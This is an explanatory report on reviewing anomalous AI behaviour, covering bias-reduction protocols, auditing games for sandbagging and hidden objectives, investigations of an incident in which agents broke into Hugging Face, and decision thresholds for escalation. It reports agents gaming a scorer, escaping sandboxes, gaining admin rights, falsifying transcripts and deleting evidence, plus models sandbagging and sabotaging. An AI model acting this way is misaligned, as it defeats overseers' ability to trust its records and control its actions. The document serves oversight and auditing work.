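MacCoun and Perlmutter argue mainly from experience in physics, not from a trial that measured accuracy. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) provide some indirect evidence from medicine. They looked at large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 reported one. The drop is what we would expect if researchers had previously been choosing outcomes that looked good, though other things also changed over those years.

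The number of reruns and the threshold for concern affect how often engineers raise false alarms or miss real problems. Suppose they rerun a task 20 times and decide beforehand to treat a behaviour as a learned habit if it appears in at least three runs. If the behaviour's true rate is 5%, which they consider harmless, they will raise a false alarm about 8% of the time, and if it is 30%, they will miss the behaviour about 4% of the time.

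They might instead check five unrelated behaviours, each with those same rates, and choose afterwards which one counts. If they choose one that looks bad whenever there is one, the false-alarm rate rises to about 32%. If they want to carry on working and choose one that looks fine whenever there is one, the miss rate rises to about 17%. Fixing the criterion in advance prevents both increases, but the criterion may still be a poor one.

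### Private estimates and real disagreement

In an open meeting, the first or most senior person to speak can sway everyone else. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to prevent this. Participants give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then revise their own in private. In a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate estimates in 12 of 16 studies, and more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five of eight.

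In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each person looks into the question and makes a private estimate, the group openly discusses why the estimates differ, and everyone makes a second private estimate. A coordinator then averages the second estimates, so the group doesn't have to agree. Hemming and colleagues tried the protocol in 2018 with 76 people, who predicted 14 facts about the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were generally more accurate than individuals' estimates, and estimates generally improved after discussion.

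Suppose three reviewers put the chance that an anomaly is dangerous at 10%, 15% and 65%. The average is 30%, but only the third reviewer has noticed that the agent deleted a download record. After hearing this, the other two might raise their estimates to 60% and 70%. Averaging without discussion would have hidden the most important evidence. Discussion can also spread a mistake, for instance if a routine clean-up script actually deleted the record, so the coordinator should keep the first estimates as well.

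Some organisations assign a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. In a 2001 experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups came up with more original ideas when someone really disagreed than when someone only played the part, but they did not measure whether the groups' conclusions were right. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested accuracy in 2006 by asking groups of three to identify the best of several job candidates. Groups did so more often when their members had disagreed beforehand, even if none of them had initially preferred the best candidate.

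Private estimates show a coordinator who really disagrees. That person can then speak first, which is probably more useful than asking someone to pretend.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence agencies in the United States and Britain teach analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a technique that Richards Heuer of the CIA devised to counter confirmation bias. It looks well suited to judging anomalies. An analyst draws a table with the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates from −2 to 2 how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.

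Because analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) counts only negative ratings, it can favor vague explanations, which predict little and so rarely conflict with the evidence. Suppose four findings fit reward hacking very well (2 each) and one clearly conflicts with it (−2). A vaguer explanation, "some kind of glitch", is neutral on three findings, fits one slightly (1) and conflicts slightly with another (−1). ACH gives reward hacking −2 and the glitch −1, so it ranks the glitch as more likely.

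*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just learned ACH and had to use it, while the other half could work as they liked. All of them estimated the chance that a captured man belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues, such as the languages he spoke. The correct answers, calculated using Bayes' rule and treating the clues as independent, were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

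The analysts who used ACH were off by 26 percentage points on average and the others by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. ACH users were much better at judging which clues were useful, but this did not make their final estimates more accurate.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same analysts' written work, so its results are not a separate test. About a third of the analysts picked the right tribe, whether or not they used ACH. Only 3 of the 25 ACH users took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others, probably because the technique has no step for base rates. Most ACH users also didn't follow the technique faithfully. Only five relied solely on the negative ratings, and nine reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table.

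These analysts averaged only 14 months in the job, and their task was artificially neat. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) therefore used vaguer evidence, such as reports from informants of doubtful reliability. ACH again brought no advantage among 227 Canadian graduates, but the experiment measured the consistency of their judgements rather than their accuracy.

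The most useful part of ACH for engineers may be listing explanations they might otherwise overlook. None of these experiments tested that step, because the participants already had the full list. A company can keep the listing step and drop the scoring.

### Adjusting and averaging estimates

Mandel and colleagues made the analysts' estimates more accurate by correcting them afterwards. The man could belong to only one of the four tribes, so the four probabilities should have totalled 100%. On average they totalled 154% among analysts who worked freely and 177% among those who used ACH. The researchers changed each analyst's estimates as little as possible to make them total 100%, usually by subtracting the same amount from each. If an engineer gives a bug 50%, reward hacking 40% and deception 30%, the total is 120%, so the same correction would subtract about 7 points from each.

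This cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted estimates brought the reduction to 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts. The gains are less impressive compared with some simple alternatives, and the results for two of these can be calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
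| Analysts' original estimates | 23 |
| Random numbers, adjusted to total 100% | 21 |
| Analysts' estimates, adjusted to total 100% | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 |
| The tribes' shares of the population | 9.5 |
| Average of all 50 analysts' adjusted estimates | 9 |

The adjustment helped random numbers about as much as it helped the analysts, so it mostly removed exaggeration and added no insight. Someone who ignored all 12 clues and repeated the base rates would have done almost as well as 50 analysts combined, but would have named the wrong tribe as the most likely. The analysts' ranking of the tribes improved steadily as the groups got larger, whereas averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking.

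Making estimates total 100% takes a minute, so reviewers can do it even if it improves accuracy only modestly. Asking for the base rate first may help more.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team prepares models with or without a hidden trait, and investigators who don't know which are which try to find it, so the organisers can check their verdicts against the right answer. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game like this at Anthropic in 2025, with four teams examining a model that had a hidden objective. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only converse with the model did not. This suggests that such access matters a great deal. But the game included no harmless models, so it tested whether investigators would miss a hidden objective, not whether they would report one that wasn't there.

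*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which investigators from the UK AI Security Institute had to say which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities in tests. Two models were sandbagging, and the other three were harmless and had no hidden abilities, though some had odd habits that could look suspicious. An easier trial game with five other models came first.

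| | Trial game | Main game, first phase | Main game, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed (person-hours) | 40 | 160 | 80 more |
| Investigators could retrain the models | No | No | Yes |
| Sandbagging models caught (of 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless models flagged (of 3) | 0 | 3 | 2 |

In both phases of the main game, the investigators classified fewer of the five models correctly than the 2.5 that coin tosses would average. They got one right in the first phase, and the only model they were willing to deploy was a sandbagger. In the second phase they got two right, catching that sandbagger but clearing the other one.

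The investigators' mistaken suspicions came partly from their expectations. The organisers had padded one small, harmless model to look bigger, so the investigators expected more of it and found its ordinary failures suspicious, such as repeating commands that had already failed. An AI agent that analysed transcripts also suspected a harmless model. When the model scored 49.9% on a science test, the agent suggested that it might have aimed for a score close to 50% to avoid suspicion. Almost any score could be explained in a similar way, so the likelihood ratio for this one is close to 1.

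The investigators also had measurements of the models' internal activity that pointed to the sandbagger they missed in the first phase. But these measurements had given false alarms elsewhere, and the team couldn't tell when to trust them.

The investigators' stated probabilities were less accurate than answering 50% for every model would have been. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, counting a sandbagger as 1 and a harmless model as 0, so lower is better. The investigators' overall estimates work out at 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated their confidence because, to win, they had to put every sandbagger at 90% or more. A company that scores its reviewers should use something like the Brier score, because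 it gives people the best expected score when they state what they really believe.

The most effective method was to train a model briefly on one correct answer to a test and see whether its score jumped. This restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The researchers therefore recommend that developers use this training in dangerous-capability tests without first establishing whether a model is sandbagging. Real sandbaggers may be harder to restore to full performance than the ones in the game.

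Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate how often these methods work. If a method catches one of two sandbagging models, its true hit rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Researchers would need about 80 dangerous cases per procedure to reliably distinguish one that catches 60% of dangers from one that catches 80%.

### Reading the worst transcripts

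A later game, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested the models and produced about 2,100 transcripts, scores and a summary report. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly. Labelling each model by coin toss would get all five right about 3% of the time.

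The automated agent's report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it combined them. In a hypothetical case where 5 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.02. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

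These saboteurs had no training in hiding their actions, so the game provides little evidence about models that do. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as released ones.

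### AI investigators

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) points out that AI agents can repeat an auditing game from scratch, which people can't do once they know the answer. One agent, given the same game as the four human teams, found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many copies separately and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This supports letting investigators work separately before they compare notes, though Anthropic developed the agent on the same game, which may have inflated both figures.

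Repeated games also make it possible to test one tool at a time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Adding the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Two other additions did worse than conversation alone. The rate was 30.9% with summaries of Petri's tests and 22.3% with a tool meant to make models more honest.

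In AuditBench, some tools brought up the right evidence when researchers tested them alone, but did not help the investigator. The investigator might hardly use the tool, fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or see the evidence but not understand it. A company should therefore test whether a new step improves the final verdict, not just whether it produces good evidence. AuditBench can't show whether a tool causes false alarms, because every model in it has something to find and the investigator gets ten guesses.

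### A short review protocol

The steps below have at least some support.

| Step | Error it targets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A coordinator gives reviewers the raw evidence without the first verdict, the launch date or the model's name | Copying a verdict, or seeing what the context suggests | Borrowed from forensics and medicine |
| 2. Reviewers write down what result would count as dangerous before they run any tests | Choosing the criterion that gives the preferred answer | Borrowed from physics and clinical trials |
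| 3. Two or three reviewers work separately, list the possible causes and give each a probability, totalling 100% | Fixating on one idea, and exaggerated estimates | Separate work tested with AI investigators in one game; the rest borrowed from intelligence analysis |
| 4. Someone reads the most suspicious transcripts in full | Losing rare evidence in averages and summaries | Tested on AI models in one game |
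| 5. The coordinator adds the base rate and reveals other relevant context in stages, recording every change of mind | Neglecting base rates, and rewriting earlier views | Borrowed from forensics and research on base rates |
| 6. Reviewers discuss their reasons, starting with whoever disagrees most, then privately estimate again, and the coordinator averages the results | Deferring to senior colleagues, and overlooking what one person knows | Borrowed from forecasting and research on groups |
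| 7. The company mixes in planted cases, both dangerous and harmless, and scores the verdicts | Not knowing the reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate | Tested on AI models in auditing games |

Steps 1, 2, 5 and 6 should reduce both misses and false alarms if they work as intended, because each removes a source of error that can cause either. Step 4 mainly prevents misses, but on its own it may add false alarms, since the worst few of 2,000 transcripts will usually look bad even if the model is harmless. Reviewers can allow for this by comparing them with the worst transcripts from a trusted model.

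No published study appears to have tested the full protocol on AI anomalies. A company could test it by randomly assigning planted cases to the full protocol or to a version with one step missing, then comparing hit rates and false-alarm rates. Collecting 80 dangerous cases for each version would take years with human reviewers, so the first tests may have to use AI investigators, even though what helps them may not help people.

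An engineer with only one colleague to help can still use several of the steps. Before asking for help, the engineer writes down a probability for each possible cause and what results would change those estimates. The colleague then reads the raw transcript and writes down their own estimates before the two compare answers.

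## Outside investigations of AI incidents

Outsiders have examined very few AI incidents in depth. The most detailed investigation so far concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI and METR agreed on terms on July 29. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

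The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They had seven agreed questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

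### What the outsiders found

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing the test, so others could learn from the results. An engineer who read a single transcript would have seen an agent cheating with some help and could easily have missed how large the operation was.

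METR also revised the explanation of why the agents attacked. The Decoder had earlier reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. In each task of the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking in. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

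METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, so most had both motives. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, so the exact split is uncertain. If it is roughly right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main motive for most of these agents.

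The test contributed to the incident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and an agent with an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for a way to cheat. OpenAI could remove those tasks, but they don't explain why agents carried on after noting in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

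### Transcripts that agents had altered

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries created by the agents. Some agents broke out of their sandboxed environment and replaced part of the software that runs their commands. The transcript could then show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

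All the false entries that METR found were small, obvious experiments. More skilful ones would be harder to spot, and the scan that counted the 96 missed at least one case that the investigators knew about from other evidence. However, the steps that set up the technique appeared in the transcript. Agents also tried to delete evidence that they had seen a flag illegitimately, but METR found no case in which they succeeded.

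Transcripts also lost their most recent activity when an agent's computing environment reset, and some ended early for unknown reasons. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

An engineer who tests rival explanations against a transcript needs to know whether the agent could have changed it. One check is to compare the transcript with a separate record. METR took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. It found the likely author of 99. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all messages whose authors were in the transcripts is about 95% to almost 100%.

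The agents could also have altered the board, because they had gained administrator rights over the systems that ran it by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR thinks they probably did not change it much, since it saw several attempts to delete messages, but none that succeeded. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record AI behaviour as critical to security.

### How later visits corrected the first

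OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during the visit. OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators did not receive the full message board until late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

On the second visit, they took 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to the 285 or so transcripts they had by then. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the collection covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it used a simple search for agents that had used the board and provided almost 1,200 transcripts, including some that METR already had.

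METR learned only on that visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. Having more data probably doesn't fully explain the discovery. If 7% of the earlier transcripts also contained false entries, the collection already included about 20 such transcripts, and an earlier scan for deception had not detected them. The investigators found the falsification after following up on that scan, then ran a new scan aimed specifically at tampering.

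They also corrected a simpler mistake. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in messages, for a stage of one of the agents' projects, but it was part of the name of the agent that had coordinated much of the work. With a fuller set of transcripts, they could see who had written each message and who had read it, and so reconstruct how the projects developed.

The extra visits thus reduced the risk of missing something. The second visit happened because the investigators asked how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts and how complete they were, and the third followed their measurement of the gap. An engineer who receives a folder of transcripts from another team can also ask how they were chosen.

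### What OpenAI controlled

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. The agreement excluded the company's handling of the incident, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. METR did not assess the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies, so no outside investigator has determined whether staff should have stopped the run after the alert on June 27.

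The day before the agreement, METR published a list of what it thinks a thorough investigation requires. Its access at OpenAI fell well short of that list. The list in the table comes from The Decoder's account.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments themselves | Nearly all the relevant agents, but with gaps in many transcripts |
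| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data | None |

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in a private version. METR paraphrased others, and says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

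METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and worried that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been blunter without them.

The investigators' reliance on AI would have been a problem even with full access. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

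The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR fears that it has judged the agents' deception too charitably, which could hide a danger, and that it may have overestimated how well they coordinated, which could create a false alarm.

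GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Models from the same company often make the same mistakes, and METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had deliberately misled it. METR could have had another company's model reread a random sample to get some idea of how much the choice of model affected the analysis. It needed AI for the work because three people could not have read that much text in six days.

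### The comparison with air-accident investigation

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in the *Guardian* in September that the United States should create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them at length. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and can subpoena evidence. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

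Under the proposal, the investigating body would open an investigation only after a clear trigger and would limit it to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and the body could work with outside experts such as METR.

An investigator with these powers could have chosen the dates, asked about June 27, and demanded access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. But legal powers would not have made the transcripts shorter or the analysis agents more reliable. A full investigation might also take longer than METR's, since METR expects one to need weeks or months.

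In its report, METR only partly answers this criticism. It calls OpenAI very forthcoming, stresses the value of bringing outsiders in early, and presents the exercise as a strong precedent. Those are good reasons for METR to have accepted the terms, but the objection still holds, because investigators need to worry about being invited back only if a company is free to refuse them. However, the nine researchers spoke openly to METR, and if investigations were compulsory, people might say less to an official who could use their words against their employer.

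A federal investigator would also need a way to learn of incidents, such as a duty on companies to report them. Fortune (2026) points out that the public knows about these hacking incidents because the companies chose to disclose them. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself, but OpenAI was the one that linked it to OpenAI's agents.

News accounts can make an investigation's findings sound worse than they were. Common Dreams wrote that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers, but METR found that the agents mainly tried to fool the scorer and automated security checks. It saw only rare and weak signs that they were trying to evade people.

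### Two organisations, the same transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic made a different arrangement after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026. A few researchers at each organisation could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group worked with versions that left out sensitive details. The organisations discussed their findings but published separate analyses, so neither had to agree to the other's wording.

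The institute could also rerun Mythos 5 under changed conditions to test whether the model's excuse explained its behaviour. METR could not do this with OpenAI's research model, so it had to infer motives mostly from what the agents had written.

Neither organisation was a neutral outsider, since Anthropic had made the model and the institute had run the test in which the attack happened. The institute has since tightened its security, but Järviniemi and colleagues focus on the model's alignment and leave the weaknesses of the test environment to other work. The two teams also exchanged findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The institute is now sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which could help with both problems.

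### Reviewing an argument before an incident

Outsiders can also check a company's claim that its models are safe. In 2025 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe. It gave METR an unredacted draft of its argument, an internal review, sample data and interviews with key employees.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with all of its reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write out a misaligned goal to act on it, so Anthropic could be overconfident about what its monitoring would catch. METR also saw almost no support for Anthropic's suggestion that being easy to trick showed Opus 4 would be bad at complex tasks.

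An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, but the totals don't show exactly how many because some issues in the final version were new. Anthropic largely agreed with the review but did not endorse every concern, and it published its report without waiting to settle the disagreements. Readers could then judge the arguments for themselves, which is harder when two parties negotiate a single text.

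METR also checked Anthropic's redactions and found them justified and clearly marked, but it could not publish the company's answers to questions about the assumptions behind the report. The companies covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve its publication. METR called this an improvement on some earlier arrangements but warned that the project was not designed to provide robust accountability.

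### A proposal for regular audits

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits of AI companies but does not plan to carry them out. Its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), would have auditors examine a whole company, including how it makes safety decisions. Such audits would cover much of what OpenAI's agreement with METR left out.

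The proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's own statements. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first as a minimum for all developers of the most capable models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

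To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would make them disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company's board and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while outsiders might see only a summary or a redacted version.

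These rules address the pressure that METR described, but few people have the skills to apply them, and AI companies often hire those who do. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that Brundage hoped to establish auditing before a crisis made it necessary. The attack on Hugging Face came six months later. Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, so they have a conflict of interest when judging how much auditing the industry needs.

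| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Speed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Unpaid, but OpenAI set the scope | Broad transcripts, but not the main model | Four weeks | Full report with redactions by OpenAI |
| UK institute and Anthropic | Both had a stake in the incident | Unredacted transcripts, and the model itself | Published in October, after a July incident | Separate reports |
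| METR's review of Anthropic's report | By invitation | Unredacted drafts and interviews | Several rounds of revision, with no incident under way | Disagreements published |
| AVERI's proposal | Rules on money, jobs and terms | Deep, and greater at higher levels | Regular audits, plus reviews after major changes such as new releases or serious incidents | At least a summary |
| A body like the NTSB | Government investigators | Legal power to compel evidence | Only after a trigger | Public findings, with some secrets protected |

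### When there is only a doubt

Almost all outside reviews so far began after harm, at a company's invitation, or both. The investigators at OpenAI already knew that something dangerous had happened and had to explain it, whereas an engineer with an unexplained log entry first has to decide whether it matters. Nobody has invited outsiders to examine a large set of anomalies that includes the harmless ones, so this kind of review has no measured hit rate or false-alarm rate.

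An engineer who is unsure about an anomaly would usually have much less material to share than there was in the Hugging Face attack, perhaps a single transcript, so outsiders might need only hours to review it. Getting access could take them longer than the review. The proposed federal investigations require a recognised incident, and an engineer's doubt does not yet count as one. AVERI's proposal also calls for reviews after other major changes, such as new releases, so a release could bring in auditors while the engineer is still unsure. The doubt alone probably would not trigger a review.

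The closest precedent is a project started by an Anthropic employee, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat parts of the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October 2026, METR and Redwood published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both projects tested monitoring systems for faults that might let a dangerous anomaly pass unnoticed, but neither judged a particular anomaly.

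When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. An outside reviewer could learn of an engineer's concern this way, but only if the engineer had already raised it and the company answered honestly.

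## When to dismiss, ask, escalate or stop

An engineer who puts the chance of danger at 7.5% still has to decide what to do. They can dismiss the anomaly, ask other people to examine it, escalate it to someone who can stop the work, or stop the work themselves if they have the authority. The best choice depends on how likely danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Acting or dismissing

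Suppose at first that the engineer can only dismiss the anomaly or act on it, either by stopping the work or by getting someone else to stop it. Let p be the probability of danger given all the evidence so far, C_F the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. As in the earlier threshold formula, acting is better when the expected cost of dismissing exceeds the expected cost of acting:

p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

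Adding p × C_F to both sides and dividing by C_F + C_M gives

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the engineer should act whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 17%, and an engineer who puts the chance at 7.5% should dismiss the anomaly.

C_M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If an agent has already published a stolen file, stopping the agent won't undo that.

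### Review as a third option

In 1980 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when a doctor who is unsure whether to treat a patient should order a test first. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below what they called the testing threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above a higher test-treatment threshold. Between the two, testing is worthwhile because the result could change the doctor's decision, and the benefit of a better decision outweighs the test's drawbacks.

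An engineer can treat a review in the same way. Let R be the cost of the review, and let h and f be the reviewers' hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the engineer follows the reviewers' verdict, the expected cost is

R + p × (1 − h) × C_M + (1 − p) × f × C_F

The engineer always pays for the review, and also bears the cost of any danger the reviewers miss and any false alarm they raise. Setting this total equal to the cost of dismissing gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to the cost of acting gives the upper one:

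lower threshold = (R + f × C_F) / (h × C_M + f × C_F)

upper threshold = [(1 − f) × C_F − R] / [(1 − h) × C_M + (1 − f) × C_F]

Suppose a false alarm wastes $100,000 of computing and staff time, a miss does $5 million of harm and a review costs $5,000. The panel of three independent reviewers described earlier has a hit rate of 0.896 and a false-alarm rate of 0.028. With these figures, the engineer should dismiss the anomaly if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 0.2%, ask for a review if the chance is between about 0.2% and 15%, and act at once if it is higher. The same thresholds apply to any dollar amounts in the same proportions.

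When the chance of danger is 7.5%, the expected loss is 3.74 for dismissing the anomaly, 0.93 for acting on it and 0.46 for having a panel review it. The chance rises to about 72% if the panel flags the anomaly and falls to about 0.9% if the panel clears it. A 0.9% chance is low enough to dismiss the anomaly if no further review is possible. It is still above the lower threshold, so another review would be worthwhile if the new reviewers were independent of the first panel, but a company may have no independent reviewers left.

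The result depends on the reviewers not sharing each other's errors or the engineer's. If the three repeat a common judgement half the time, the range in which review is worthwhile shrinks to anomalies with a 0.3% to 10% chance of danger. The 893 anomalies that the engineer dismissed still have a 0.2% chance each, so reviewing them all would be just about worthwhile with an independent panel but not with this one.

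The thresholds also move when the costs change.

| Cost of a miss | Cost of a review | Dismiss below | Act at once above | Best choice at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.7% | 62% | Review |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 15% | Review |
| 500 | 0.05 | 0.02% | 1.7% | Act |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 7.6% | Review, but only just |
| 50 | 0.9 | 2% | 2% | Act, since a review costs too much |

When missing a danger is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the engineer should act on a 7.5% chance of danger without waiting for the panel, because the panel would miss about one danger in ten.

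### When harm can happen during the review

An agent that is still running can do damage before the reviewers finish. Suppose that a fifth of the harm from a miss would happen during the review. Even a danger that the panel catches then costs 10. If the chance of a real danger is 7.5%, the expected cost of a review rises from 0.46 to 1.13, which is more than the expected cost of stopping the work at once.

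The engineer can avoid most of this harm by pausing the work while the panel investigates. A pause usually does less harm than a full false alarm, because the work can resume where it left off.

| Choice at a 7.5% chance of danger | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Dismiss | 3.74 |
| Review while the work continues | 1.13 |
| Stop and treat the anomaly as dangerous | 0.93 |
| Pause for a day at a cost of 0.1, then follow the panel's verdict | 0.56 |

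With these figures, the pause is justified once the chance of danger exceeds about 1.1%. Above about 13%, the engineer should treat the anomaly as dangerous without waiting for a verdict.

A pause can be partial. For the sandboxed agent that contacted a code-hosting site, cutting the network connection, revoking the agent's passwords and holding back new runs might be enough. Before anyone restarts or repairs the machine, the engineer should copy the transcripts, network logs and exact model version to somewhere the agent can't reach. A reset can erase the latest entries, as it did during the Hugging Face attack. If the agent is doing damage, the engineer should cut the connection before copying anything, since that takes seconds and needn't erase anything.

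Whoever pauses the work should write down what would justify restarting it. OpenAI restarted its tests in July before it had explained why the agents were cooperating, and the agents were back on the internet within a day.

Companies can also pause work on a much larger scale. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. Such a pause is far more disruptive than holding one test for a day, so it requires a greater danger or stronger evidence.

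### Estimating severity

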